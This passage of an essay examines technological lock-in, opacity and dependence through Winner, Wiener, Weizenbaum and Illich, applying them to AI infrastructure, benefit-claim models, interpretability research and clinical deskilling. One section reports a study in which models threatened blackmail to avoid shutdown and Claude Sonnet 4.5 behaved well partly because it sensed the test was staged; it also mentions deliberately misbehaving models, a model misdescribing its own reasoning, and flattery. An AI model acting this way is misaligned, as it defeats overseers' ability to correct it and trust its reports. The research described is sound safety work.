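After this exchange, anyone who calls a case of lock-in harmful has more to prove. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) distinguish three situations in which an early choice still binds people. In the first, the choice is still as good as any other. In the second, it turns out worse than an alternative whose merits nobody could have known at the time, and changing it now would cost too much. In the third, it is worse than a known alternative that people could reach, or once could have reached, for less than the benefit of having it. They regard only the third as a market failure. Establishing such a failure requires evidence that the alternative is better and a workable way to reach it that costs less than the gain, including the cost of running the policy.

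They think such cases are rare in markets, because somebody can usually profit by ending them. The owner of a better technology can sell it cheaply to early customers. A large buyer can switch all at once, and ordinary buyers can look ahead and guess what others will buy. In their example, the home video recorder, Sony's Betamax had a two-year start on VHS, but VHS offered longer recording times and overtook it. Arthur's newcomers look only at the present, and would never have let that happen. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David replied that his ideas had subtler implications for policy than his critics presumed.

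Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident about governments and the law. People who would gain from changing a legal or government system may be unable to pay or persuade those who control it, and nobody profits from selling a better one.

Their test also leaves much of Winner's question unanswered. Suppose the residents of a town regret their waterworks, but replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth. By this standard nothing has gone wrong, yet the residents are just as stuck. The result also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Arthur's model includes only the people who choose a technology. A family living downwind of a power station has made no such choice, and would be counted only if an official thought to include them.

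### Data centres, software and suppliers

The best evidence of entrenchment in AI concerns capital, provided we separate what companies have already done from what they or their advisers expect. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment for the German Informatics Society, gives figures of both kinds. Researchers estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. Google reported that its emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019. Microsoft reported a rise of 29 per cent since 2020, which Schön and colleagues attribute largely to construction for AI. Emissions are only an indirect sign of construction, but they reflect what companies have already done.

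The consultancy McKinsey forecast in 2024 that world demand for data-centre capacity would grow from roughly 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI accounting for about 70 per cent of that demand. If the trend in training costs continues, a single model could cost more than a billion dollars to train by 2027.

A forecast can help to get a data centre built, though the data centre limits people's choices only once it exists. David suggested that a system may beat its rivals because buyers expect it to. If utilities build for 219 gigawatts and demand reaches only 171, the owners of the spare capacity will have a strong reason to look for new uses for AI, as the German chemists looked for new uses for hydrogen.

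Most of this investment would still be useful after a change of model. Buildings, cooling systems and grid connections can serve any model, and so can most of the chips, although engineers may have to rework software written for one manufacturer's hardware. Chips also age much faster than dams or railway lines, so spending on them ties owners down for less time. Spending on training is tied more closely to a single model. When a better one replaces it, the developer keeps the experience and perhaps the data, but may earn nothing from the old model. Data centres therefore commit their owners to large-scale computing more firmly than to any particular AI company.

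A business that rents a model from a supplier may own no special equipment, but its staff have written instructions for the model, connected it to company records and learned where it goes wrong. If the business switches to another model, it can still use the records and a good set of test cases, provided that it keeps its own copies, but it will probably have to rewrite and retest the instructions. If the supplier has adapted a model to the company's data, the supplier usually keeps the adapted version. Switching is hardest when the model is part of the software that the company also uses for email, documents and passwords, because dropping the model may mean replacing all of that software.

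There is little evidence on how often this traps customers. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) lists market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routines among the things that can make AI's path irreversible, but gives no data. Cloud computing, which many companies use to run AI, is a rough guide. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that cloud customers seldom switch provider, and that charges for moving data and technical differences between providers discourage switching. However, satisfied customers also stay, so a low switching rate does not by itself measure lock-in. New legal rights to switch may also make leaving easier.

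Governments have also begun to rely on AI suppliers. In August 2025 the GSA, which had commissioned Strong's typing study, announced that OpenAI would let federal agencies use the business version of ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency. In Arthur's model, adopters are cheapest to win at the start, which may explain such an offer. Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that the owner of a better product would make the same offer, so we can't tell from the low price whether the agencies are settling on a worse one. The prices agencies pay after such offers end, and the number of agencies that leave, would be better evidence.

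The organisations around AI are starting to resemble those that Hughes studied. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes a network of technology companies, investors, research bodies and government agencies that support one another, and notes that the US government considers AI critical to military dominance. He expects that public opposition and conflict could still divert or reverse AI's development. His historical comparisons make this plausible but do not show how likely it is.

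Even an easy change of supplier may do little for the people a system affects. Suppose a benefits office replaces the model it uses to decide which claims to investigate with another company's. The office can change suppliers, but this does not help a claimant who objected to any machine judging her claim. By then, the office may also have let go the staff who knew how to do the work without a model.

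## How a system becomes hard to understand

A clerk who checks benefit claims by hand can explain to a claimant what happened to her claim. If the office replaces the clerk with a computer, the claim may go through the same steps, but nobody has to follow them. Winner thought this was happening throughout society by the 1970s, deepening an ignorance that specialisation had already produced. Other writers of the period said systems were hard to understand because machines were fast and programmers kept patching old software. Machine learning has since added behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed.

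### Specialists and sealed devices

Winner measures ignorance by how much of the available knowledge a person or organisation does not grasp. A well-read person can therefore learn something every day and still become more ignorant, because other people's discoveries pile up faster. The writer Arthur Koestler had complained that modern man lives as an "urban barbarian", using taps and light switches without caring how they work. Winner accepts the description but thinks the blame is unfair, because nobody has time to learn more than a small part of what keeps a city running.

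Winner traces the problem to the way people build things. Engineers divide a task into parts, specialists improve each part, and someone reassembles them. The public receives the finished product, but the knowledge behind it stays with the specialists, each of whom is a layperson in every other field. Winner calls the result manifest complexity, meaning that so many people and activities depend on one another that no one can follow all the connections, although anyone can see that they exist. An air traveller, for example, takes it on faith that check-in staff, security guards and ground crew know their jobs, a kind of trust that Winner considers closer to religion than to science.

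The complexity that designers conceal inside devices grows as electronics take over these connections. Banks, travel agents and factories used to run on conversation and paperwork, so some person had to deal with each step. Winner thought computerised accounting might replace money within a decade or so. He was wrong about the date, but most payments in rich countries now pass through computers.

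Someone who wants to dispute a decision can no longer trace it through the people and paperwork involved. But a computer can record every step more completely than a clerk would if its designers build that in, and the person can follow the record if the computer's owner agrees to show it. Concealment is therefore partly a choice, though Winner's description barely allows for the possibility of such a record.

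Winner's most striking example of fragmented knowledge involves well-funded experts. In 1966 a group of defence analysts reviewed the American bombing of North Vietnam and concluded that it had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. Intelligence staff had been good at counting wrecked bridges and railway tracks, but they assessed the bombing and the war in the South separately and had no adequate method for relating the two. The case also counts a little against Winner's argument, because a few analysts with access to the files did manage to relate them after some months. They then recommended an elaborate barrier of sensors and weapons, which they expected the North Vietnamese to overcome and the Americans to keep improving.

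### Machines that act before anyone can object

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, accepted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later". But he worried that they might understand it too late for their criticism to be of use, because a machine can finish its task long before anyone works out how it did it. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can react.

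A working off switch is of little use to an owner who can't tell when to stop the machine. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are. In Wiener's example, the owner of an automatic bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible, and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

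Six months was long enough that a weekly sales report would have saved the factory. Whether someone can intervene in time depends on how fast useful information reaches them compared with how fast the machine acts. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance. Engineers can meet this requirement by reporting sooner or by making the machine wait, though a company with faster competitors will not want the delay.

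### Programs without authors

Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, quoted Wiener's warning and said it had come true. He began with two programs that did not worry him, Dendral, which did expert work in chemistry, and Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Both drew on explicit theories, so unless the program contains an error, someone who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer must disagree with a particular piece of mathematics, which they can check.

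Many of the programs that managers, governments and armed forces relied on had no such theory behind them. Teams of programmers had strung techniques together over many years and kept whatever worked. By the time people came to depend on a large system, most of its original programmers had left or moved on to other projects, so nobody understood it. Weizenbaum had in mind the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games that officials played in the Pentagon.

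Weizenbaum concluded that organisations make decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly, and that they can't safely alter those rules, because a substantial change to a program that nobody understands will probably stop it working. A system can therefore become hard to reverse because it is hard to understand. Weizenbaum recalled that his father used to end arguments by saying "it is written". He could at least read what was written, imagine its author and disagree with him, but he thought that with the Pentagon's systems there was nobody to disagree with.

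His student Ronni Rosenberg made the idea more exact in her master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980). Understanding varies with the person and the purpose, and she applied this point to software. The clerks who use an airline's reservation system every day may find it clear, while the analysts who have to modify it are baffled. She also counted the people who design, maintain and use a program as part of the system. A programmer could follow every line of code and still not know whether the program addresses the problem its users believe it is solving.

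Most of the causes Rosenberg lists are ordinary office practices. Managers reward programmers for getting a program to run and allow little time for writing down how it works. They divide the labour so finely that each programmer sees only a fragment of the system. The team that maintains a system is seldom the team that designed it. Rosenberg quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, on the programmer who has lost track of the details, begins to hope instead of knowing, and watches the program as if it were a person who might do anything. She denies that size alone is to blame, since Dendral and the algebra program Macsyma were very large but remained comprehensible because they were based on good theories.

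Neither Rosenberg nor Weizenbaum measured how common such systems were. Rosenberg relied on published writings and on conversations with computer scientists, who named examples of their own, often operating systems. Weizenbaum also overstated how hard such systems are to get rid of. He wrote that no one could do away with certain disliked operating systems, but users have since abandoned most of those he could have meant.

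Bruce Buchanan, one of the scientists behind Dendral, gave a more constructive answer in his review of Weizenbaum's 1976 book. In the review, part of which akito-fujita (2023) reproduces, he agrees that programs are hard to understand and calls this a great shortcoming. But he argues that a program becomes less dangerous in anyone's hands if it can explain its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This works well when people wrote the reasoning into the program.

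Speed and patching both contributed to a failure at Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that a technician had failed to install new software on one of the firm's eight order-handling servers. That server still held a routine that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and incoming orders triggered it. In about 45 minutes the routine sent millions of orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff trying to stop it made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. Investigators could explain the failure afterwards, as Wiener would have expected.

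### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Wiener had also noticed a program whose behaviour nobody had fully specified. IBM had developed a machine that played draughts by giving numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. It periodically stopped playing to review earlier games and find the weights that best matched the winning ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such methods leave the designer without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its results.

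Even so, people had chosen the factors, and the programmer could have printed the weights and read them. In a modern neural network, training produces the factors too. Engineers write the training program and choose the examples, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the network's output is good enough. An engineer can print all of these numbers and still not know why the network flagged one claim and passed another.

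In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three kinds of opacity that people tend to run together:

- **Secrecy.** A company or agency hides how its system works, to protect its business or to stop people from gaming the system.
- **Lack of technical training.** Most people cannot read code, so publishing it tells them little.
- **Opacity inherent in machine learning.** A learned model combines a huge number of variables in ways that do not match how people reason, so that even an expert with full access may be unable to say why it gave a particular result.

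These obstacles call for different remedies. A court can order a company to open its files, and schools can teach programming, but neither measure makes a large network readable. A claimant whose benefits office has rented a model may face all the obstacles at once. Winner's chapter deals mainly with the lack of training, because he mainly blames the time it takes to learn. It is less useful to someone like the retired engineer under the power line, whose only obstacle is secrecy.

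Some trained systems are inherently harder to understand than others. Training can produce a short list of yes-or-no questions that a caseworker could apply by hand. An office that buys a large neural network instead has usually decided that better performance is worth making its decisions harder to understand, and the people whose claims the office judges seldom take part in that choice.

### Whether access is enough

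Winner raises an objection to his own account. People don't need to understand electricity to run a waste-disposal unit, or airline management to fly. They only need to know what to use and where to plug it in, and not having to know more frees them to work, travel and enjoy themselves.

Weizenbaum's granddaughter Natalie quotes a passage from his 1976 book in which he says that understanding something always means understanding it "at a certain level". An actuary uses mathematical tools whose foundations he almost certainly doesn't understand, and anyone who gives change relies on arithmetic without caring about its axioms. If even experts rely on tools they don't fully understand, not knowing how a system works is no fault in itself.

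Winner replies that the busy users of modern devices are passive in a more important respect, because they have almost no influence on how engineers design the systems around them, how operators run them or what the systems produce. He adds that even the militant consumers of the 1970s wanted goods so reliable that nobody would need to ask how companies made them. His description is fair, but many people would happily accept this arrangement. A passenger who trusts the aviation regulator, for example, loses little by not understanding jet engines.

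The objection fails more clearly for people who do not use the system. A claimant whom a model selects for investigation has no access to it and gets no convenience in return for not understanding it. To answer the suspicion against her, she needs to know what the office based its decision on.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody needs to understand the whole system. In his view, organisations do and should move by small steps, each attending to its own concerns, and bargaining between them takes account of most people's interests because nearly every interest has some agency as its watchdog. Winner doubts that the parts will keep working together when changes come fast or connections multiply. Lindblom himself did not claim that every interest has a powerful enough watchdog, and people who do not know that a system affects them are among the most likely to lack one.

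### Whether new tools restore the overview

Winner considers a second objection, that science will supply the missing understanding, perhaps through systems theory or artificial intelligence. He finds no candidate that works. His main example is the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who hoped to reunite the sciences by finding mathematical laws that hold for all systems, whether physical, biological or social. Years later, Bertalanffy complained that the technical training students received was making systems theory one more academic specialty among hundreds.

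Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks, offers the objection better support. Its aim is more modest than Bertalanffy's because it tries to explain only a single device. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced some of the steps inside one of the company's Claude models. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The paper reports that the tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Wiener's problem also returns, because the model answers in seconds, while understanding how it handled even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours.

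A study from July 2026 went further. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make a model likely to produce a particular word, either now or later. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, *h*, for every position in the text. The researchers calculated how a slight change in this list would alter the corresponding list at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the answers over many positions in a thousand texts. For each layer ℓ this gave them a table of numbers, the averaged Jacobian *J*:

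*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, t′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

To read a layer, they multiply its list by this table and apply the model's own last step, which turns a final list into a score for each word in the vocabulary:

word scores = softmax( *W* × norm( *J*(ℓ) × *h*(ℓ) ) )

Here *W* is the model's table for converting lists into words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The highest-ranked words give a rough label for what the layer holds. Averaging over many texts filters out effects peculiar to one passage and picks out words that the model is generally ready to produce from such a state. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens.

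A label could be accurate even if the pattern it describes played no part in producing the answer, so the researchers also changed the patterns. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plainer account of the study, describes a prompt that asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens partway through, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They also replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" in four prompts about capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match. This is strong evidence that the model uses these patterns to work out some of its answers.

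The researchers also used the lens to find a weakness in a safety test. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and his plan to shut it down. Some earlier models had threatened blackmail in this situation. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but "fake" and "fictional" ranked high in the lens before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, the model threatened blackmail in some of the runs. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on signs that the situation was staged, which nobody could have learned from its replies.

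The researchers also tried the lens on models that colleagues had trained to misbehave. Across 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared often at the start of the misbehaving model's answers and almost never in a normal model's. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew roughly what was wrong and had listed the suspicious words in advance, which made the task easier than finding a flaw that no one suspects.

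### What the lens leaves out

Anthropic reports that the patterns the lens can read make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and cover only a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers removed the most active patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. Much of the model's processing therefore happens in activity the lens does not show. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage. The model then called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in perfect Spanish.

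This gap could matter a good deal to a claimant. If training had taught a model to mark down claims from certain districts as automatically as it continues a Spanish sentence, the lens might show nothing unusual. The basic method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Nobody yet knows what determines which concepts enter the readable part.

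Some of the interpretations are uncertain too. When the researchers told the model not to think of something, the concept usually turned up anyway, often along with the word "damn". Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a trace of the model monitoring itself, but say they have not shown that the failure caused the word to appear. Outside checks are important because the researchers were studying their own employer's product. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, has reproduced some of the findings on a model whose parameters are public.

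Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is an easier way to follow them because it requires no special tools. However, OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its newest model has become harder to monitor. Written text can also leave out what the lens picks up. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, choosing the option it had earlier rejected. The lens showed the word "BUT" ranking high inside the model, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for that option.

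Winner's reply needs some revision, because researchers can now explain particular steps in a model's work and test their explanations by changing those steps, which is more than systems theory achieved. But they still have no general picture of how such a model works, and interpretability has become a specialty of its own, much as Bertalanffy's theory did.

The new understanding is mostly limited to a small group of specialists. The lens requires access to the numbers inside a model, so outsiders can use it only on models with open weights, whose developers have published the parameters. For Claude, outsiders depend on what Anthropic chooses to examine and report. Research may therefore reduce the opacity inherent in machine learning without reducing the opacity caused by secrecy or by people's lack of technical training.

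Even a perfect version of the lens would not by itself help the claimant. It produces a ranked list of words for each layer and each position in a text, but she wants to know whether the office had her income right. An auditor who used it to find that a model was marking down claims from her district could tell her so without explaining the mathematics. But somebody would have to commission the audit, give the auditor access to the model and let the auditor publish the result. Legal rights to an explanation may help with this, though an explanation that satisfies an engineer may not help a layperson judge the decision.

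## Dependence, and what switching a system off shows

Even if the claimant learns that the model marks down claims from her district, she can complain but can't go elsewhere, because nobody else pays unemployment benefit and her rent is due. Winner's third rule, which ranks technologies by the dependence they create, is about people in her position. Dependence is the degree to which people can no longer meet a need without a particular system. Reversal here means stopping that system, for a month or for good.

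### Why dependence discourages change

Winner thought dependence leaves people in no position to change a system. Any serious change might interrupt the supply of something they can't go without, such as water. Since they have lost their other ways of getting it, an interruption would hurt them at once, while the benefits of the change would come later, if at all. They can't judge the risk if they don't understand the system, or reduce it by going slowly if they don't control the system. The people who run the system can count on those who depend on it to be cautious. Winner also warned that reformers may design a freer technology and then lose that freedom by making everyone depend on it.

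His claim that such people can't change the system at all is too strong. In the late 1980s, Americans with AIDS depended on drug researchers and regulators for their lives. They taught themselves the science, protested outside the Food and Drug Administration, and won earlier access to experimental drugs and a part in planning trials. They had little to lose by disrupting the system, and they had learned enough to argue with the people who ran it. Most people who depend on a waterworks have a lot to lose if it is disrupted and don't know enough about it to argue with the people who run it.

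### Radical monopoly

Winner says little about how people lose their other options. Illich had already described one way in *Tools for Conviviality*, which he called radical monopoly. In an ordinary monopoly, one brand controls a market. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, a thirsty person could still drink water. A monopoly becomes radical when one type of product dominates how people meet a need and drives out what they used to do for themselves. Illich's main example is Los Angeles, where cars, whoever makes them, have made the city almost impossible to cross on foot or by bicycle.

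An example with invented numbers shows why this is easy to miss. A woman lives ten minutes' walk from a shop, or three minutes by car, so the car saves her seven minutes. Once most of her neighbours drive, the shop closes and a supermarket opens on the ring road, ten minutes away by car and fifty on foot. The car now saves her forty minutes, although the trip takes the same ten minutes as her old walk. If asked what the car was worth to her, she would truthfully give a much higher figure than before.

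Laws can have the same effect. Mexico set minimum standards for new houses to protect buyers from bad builders. According to Illich, a man building his own house in his spare time couldn't meet them, and the real rent of an industrially built home exceeded the whole income of 80 per cent of the population. In Massachusetts, the share of one-family homes built by their owners fell from 32 per cent in 1945 to 11 per cent in 1970, even though the tools and materials for self-building had improved. Mexican families knew how to bury their dead, so undertakers struggled to find customers until they controlled the new cemeteries.

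Illich thought people generally discover a radical monopoly too late. He observed that many more people oppose cars than oppose driving them, because each driver considers the harm from one car insignificant. Campaigns for safer cars and better roads make the problem worse for anyone who would rather walk. By the time people object, they may have lost the skills to manage without the product and find it hard to imagine an alternative.

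His judgement of what people could do without is less reliable. He predicted that efforts to feed the hungry would increase starvation by 1985, but the share of people in poor countries who went hungry fell. He also treats medicine much as he treats burial. Families once knew how to bury their dead, but they never knew how to remove an appendix, so they did not give up an ability by relying on surgeons.

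### Dependence that people can live with

The surgeon example is part of a more general reply to Winner and Illich. People who specialise must depend on one another, but they are far better off than if everyone grew their own food and set their own bones. If all dependence counted as a defect, so would most of civilisation. Illich did not want self-sufficiency either. Ill Will's *Illich as Revolutionary* quotes him defining conviviality as "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence".

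So it matters which kinds of dependence remove the power to refuse. Someone who buys bread depends on a baker, but she can go to another baker or eat rice for a week, and the baker needs her business. A household has only one water company and can't wait a week for water. But if the town owns the company, residents who could never refuse alone can still vote out the council. A diabetic who relies on a single foreign manufacturer for insulin can't switch, wait or vote out the people in charge, and the manufacturer would lose little if she stopped buying.

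Winner's rule does not fit the benefit claimant. She depends on the benefit and would be glad to be rid of the model that checks her claim, but the office has tied the two together. The model would score well under the rule because it creates almost no dependence among the people whose claims it checks, yet they can't refuse it. An assessment of dependence therefore has to include whatever the system controls access to.

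### Disconnection as a research method

People who have never been without a system are poor judges of how much they need it. Winner proposed disconnecting a system for a while and studying the results, a method he called epistemological Luddism. The name comes from the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, but Winner rules out breaking machines or doing anything that would put lives at risk. By his account, the original Luddites asked whether a new machine improved the product and whether it improved the work, and wanted to ban it if either answer was no.

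In the simplest version, a group agrees to give up the car, television or telephone for a time. Its members record the needs, habits and discomforts that appear. Winner compares these to an addict's withdrawal symptoms and treats them as the main data. The group then decides whether to start using the technology again, and on what terms. A school, factory or public agency could also disconnect an important link in its own organisation. Winner expects some chaos, but thinks it is better for it to be visible.

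He also suggests that society could stop repairing systems that are breaking down, including motorways and centralised water supplies. This conflicts with his own safety condition. If a city let its sewers fail, people would become ill, and those who could not afford to move would suffer most.

Even a careful disconnection is better at measuring how much people depend on a system now than at showing how they would live if it had never spread. In the first few weeks, people feel the shock of losing the system as well as the lack of it. If a town gives up cars for a month, its supermarket will still be on the ring road, and the shops might take years to move back. A single volunteer who gives up the telephone learns only what it is like to be the one person without one.

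Winner knew of nobody who had tried it, except perhaps the writer Paul Goodman. Since then, researchers with other purposes have come fairly close.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran a randomised experiment much like Winner's version with volunteers. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, they recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61 per cent named a sum below $102. The researchers randomly assigned these people either to be paid to deactivate or to keep their accounts.

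Deactivation freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. Their reported well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Some weeks after the experiment they were still using the Facebook app about 22 per cent less than the other group, and they now asked for less money to give it up again. Allcott and colleagues think this suggests that the usual economic measures may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. The results also support Winner's claim that people can learn something from a disconnection that they could not have said beforehand.

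The experiment left out the 39 per cent who wanted more money, and they probably included the people most dependent on Facebook. It also disconnected individuals while their friends stayed. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) addressed this limit in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a study of American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. This is close to Illich's remark about cars. Many students used TikTok mainly because the others did, and researchers who removed one person at a time would count their reluctance to leave as a benefit of the product.

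### Doctors without their software

People who depend on a system can also lose the skill of working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that installed such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. Before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did with the software off.

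With the software on, the rate was 25.3 per cent. Someone who compared only the days with and without AI would conclude that it helped doctors find more adenomas, though they had found more before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the value of AI in this way. If so, the software is like the car in the calculation above, which saved more time only because walking had become harder.

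The Polish evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Although the alternation of days was random, the comparison with the earlier period was not randomised. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme and the clinics took more people from their waiting lists, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't correct for. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

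A Norwegian trial came closer to Winner's method, because it took the software away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the software. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so its percentages can't be compared with the Polish ones.

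| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on alternate days) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the software. After it was removed, their results were about the same as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have relied on the software while they had it, and that the effect may fade once it has gone. That is plausible, but the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last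 phase, and the trial could have missed a moderate loss of skill.

People who learn with the software from the beginning pose a separate problem, because they may have no earlier skill to return to. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that such training improved doctors' later work, but they studied only six doctors. A hospital could measure how dependent its staff had become by switching the software off on random days and recording the results. Patients examined on those days would bear the risk, so the hospital would need to watch the results closely.

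### Algorithms that governments gave up

Winner believed that societies almost never consider taking down a working system. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand in which an automated decision system had been stopped, paused or banned. Thirty-one of the systems were already in use, nine ended after a pilot, and three ended during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

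Cancellations usually had several causes. Government bodies' doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical reporting in 24 and legal action in 19. Of the systems already in use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. Redden and colleagues searched for cancellations by asking experts and reading public documents, and few governments publish a list of the systems they run. Their count therefore shows that cancellation is possible, but the share of such systems that governments cancel can't be calculated from it.

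One of their cases is Robodebt, an Australian system for finding people the state had overpaid. It often took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her $1,000 every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income while claiming, and the agency demands its money back. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to repay about A$721 million.

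When Robodebt stopped, benefit payments continued because they did not depend on the averaging. Many systems on the list, such as fraud detectors and predictive policing tools, likewise judge people who do not rely on them, so officials can switch them off without depriving anyone of something essential. The computers that pay the benefits would be much harder to switch off. These cancellations therefore count against Winner's general pessimism but hardly test his argument about dependence. They also show that people with very little economic power can get a system stopped if courts and journalists take up their case, although in Australia this took about three years.

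### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the usual model for most users. Many users protested. Some had built work routines around the old model, while others said they had lost a friend and complained that GPT-5 was cold. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later called the sudden removal a mistake and said that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology. He promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

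As an experiment in disconnection, this was badly designed. Nobody had agreed to it, there was no comparison group, and the people who wrote about their grief were the ones who felt it most. The low January figure of 0.1 per cent is also hard to interpret, because it came from the company that wanted to retire the model, and by then only subscribers who went looking for GPT-4o could use it. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 per cent could still mean several hundred thousand people.

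The protests do show that people can become attached to a system without depending on it in Winner's sense. Anyone who wanted help with a letter could use plenty of other models. But users couldn't replace GPT-4o's manner, because OpenAI had never published the model's weights and no other company could run it. For people who relied on it for companionship, the loss may have been as serious as losing a practical service, and Winner's rule and Illich's concept barely cover them.

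OpenAI made all the decisions. Users influenced one of them because they could cancel subscriptions and embarrass the company in public, but free users did not get GPT-4o back. Not everyone affected wanted it back. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT running on GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI had already rolled back one update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and flattery is close to the warmth that many users missed. A fair decision about withdrawing GPT-4o would have had to weigh the interests of attached users against those of families like the Raines, and no body outside the company had that job.

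### Institutions that stop needing people

OpenAI restored GPT-4o partly because it needed its subscribers. States have likewise always needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need has helped keep institutions responsive to human interests, and that AI could remove it without machines suddenly seizing power. A company without employees can't face a strike, and a government that can raise its revenue from automated firms and police its streets with machines has less reason to keep its citizens content. People might keep their votes and legal rights for a long time while these gradually lost their effect.

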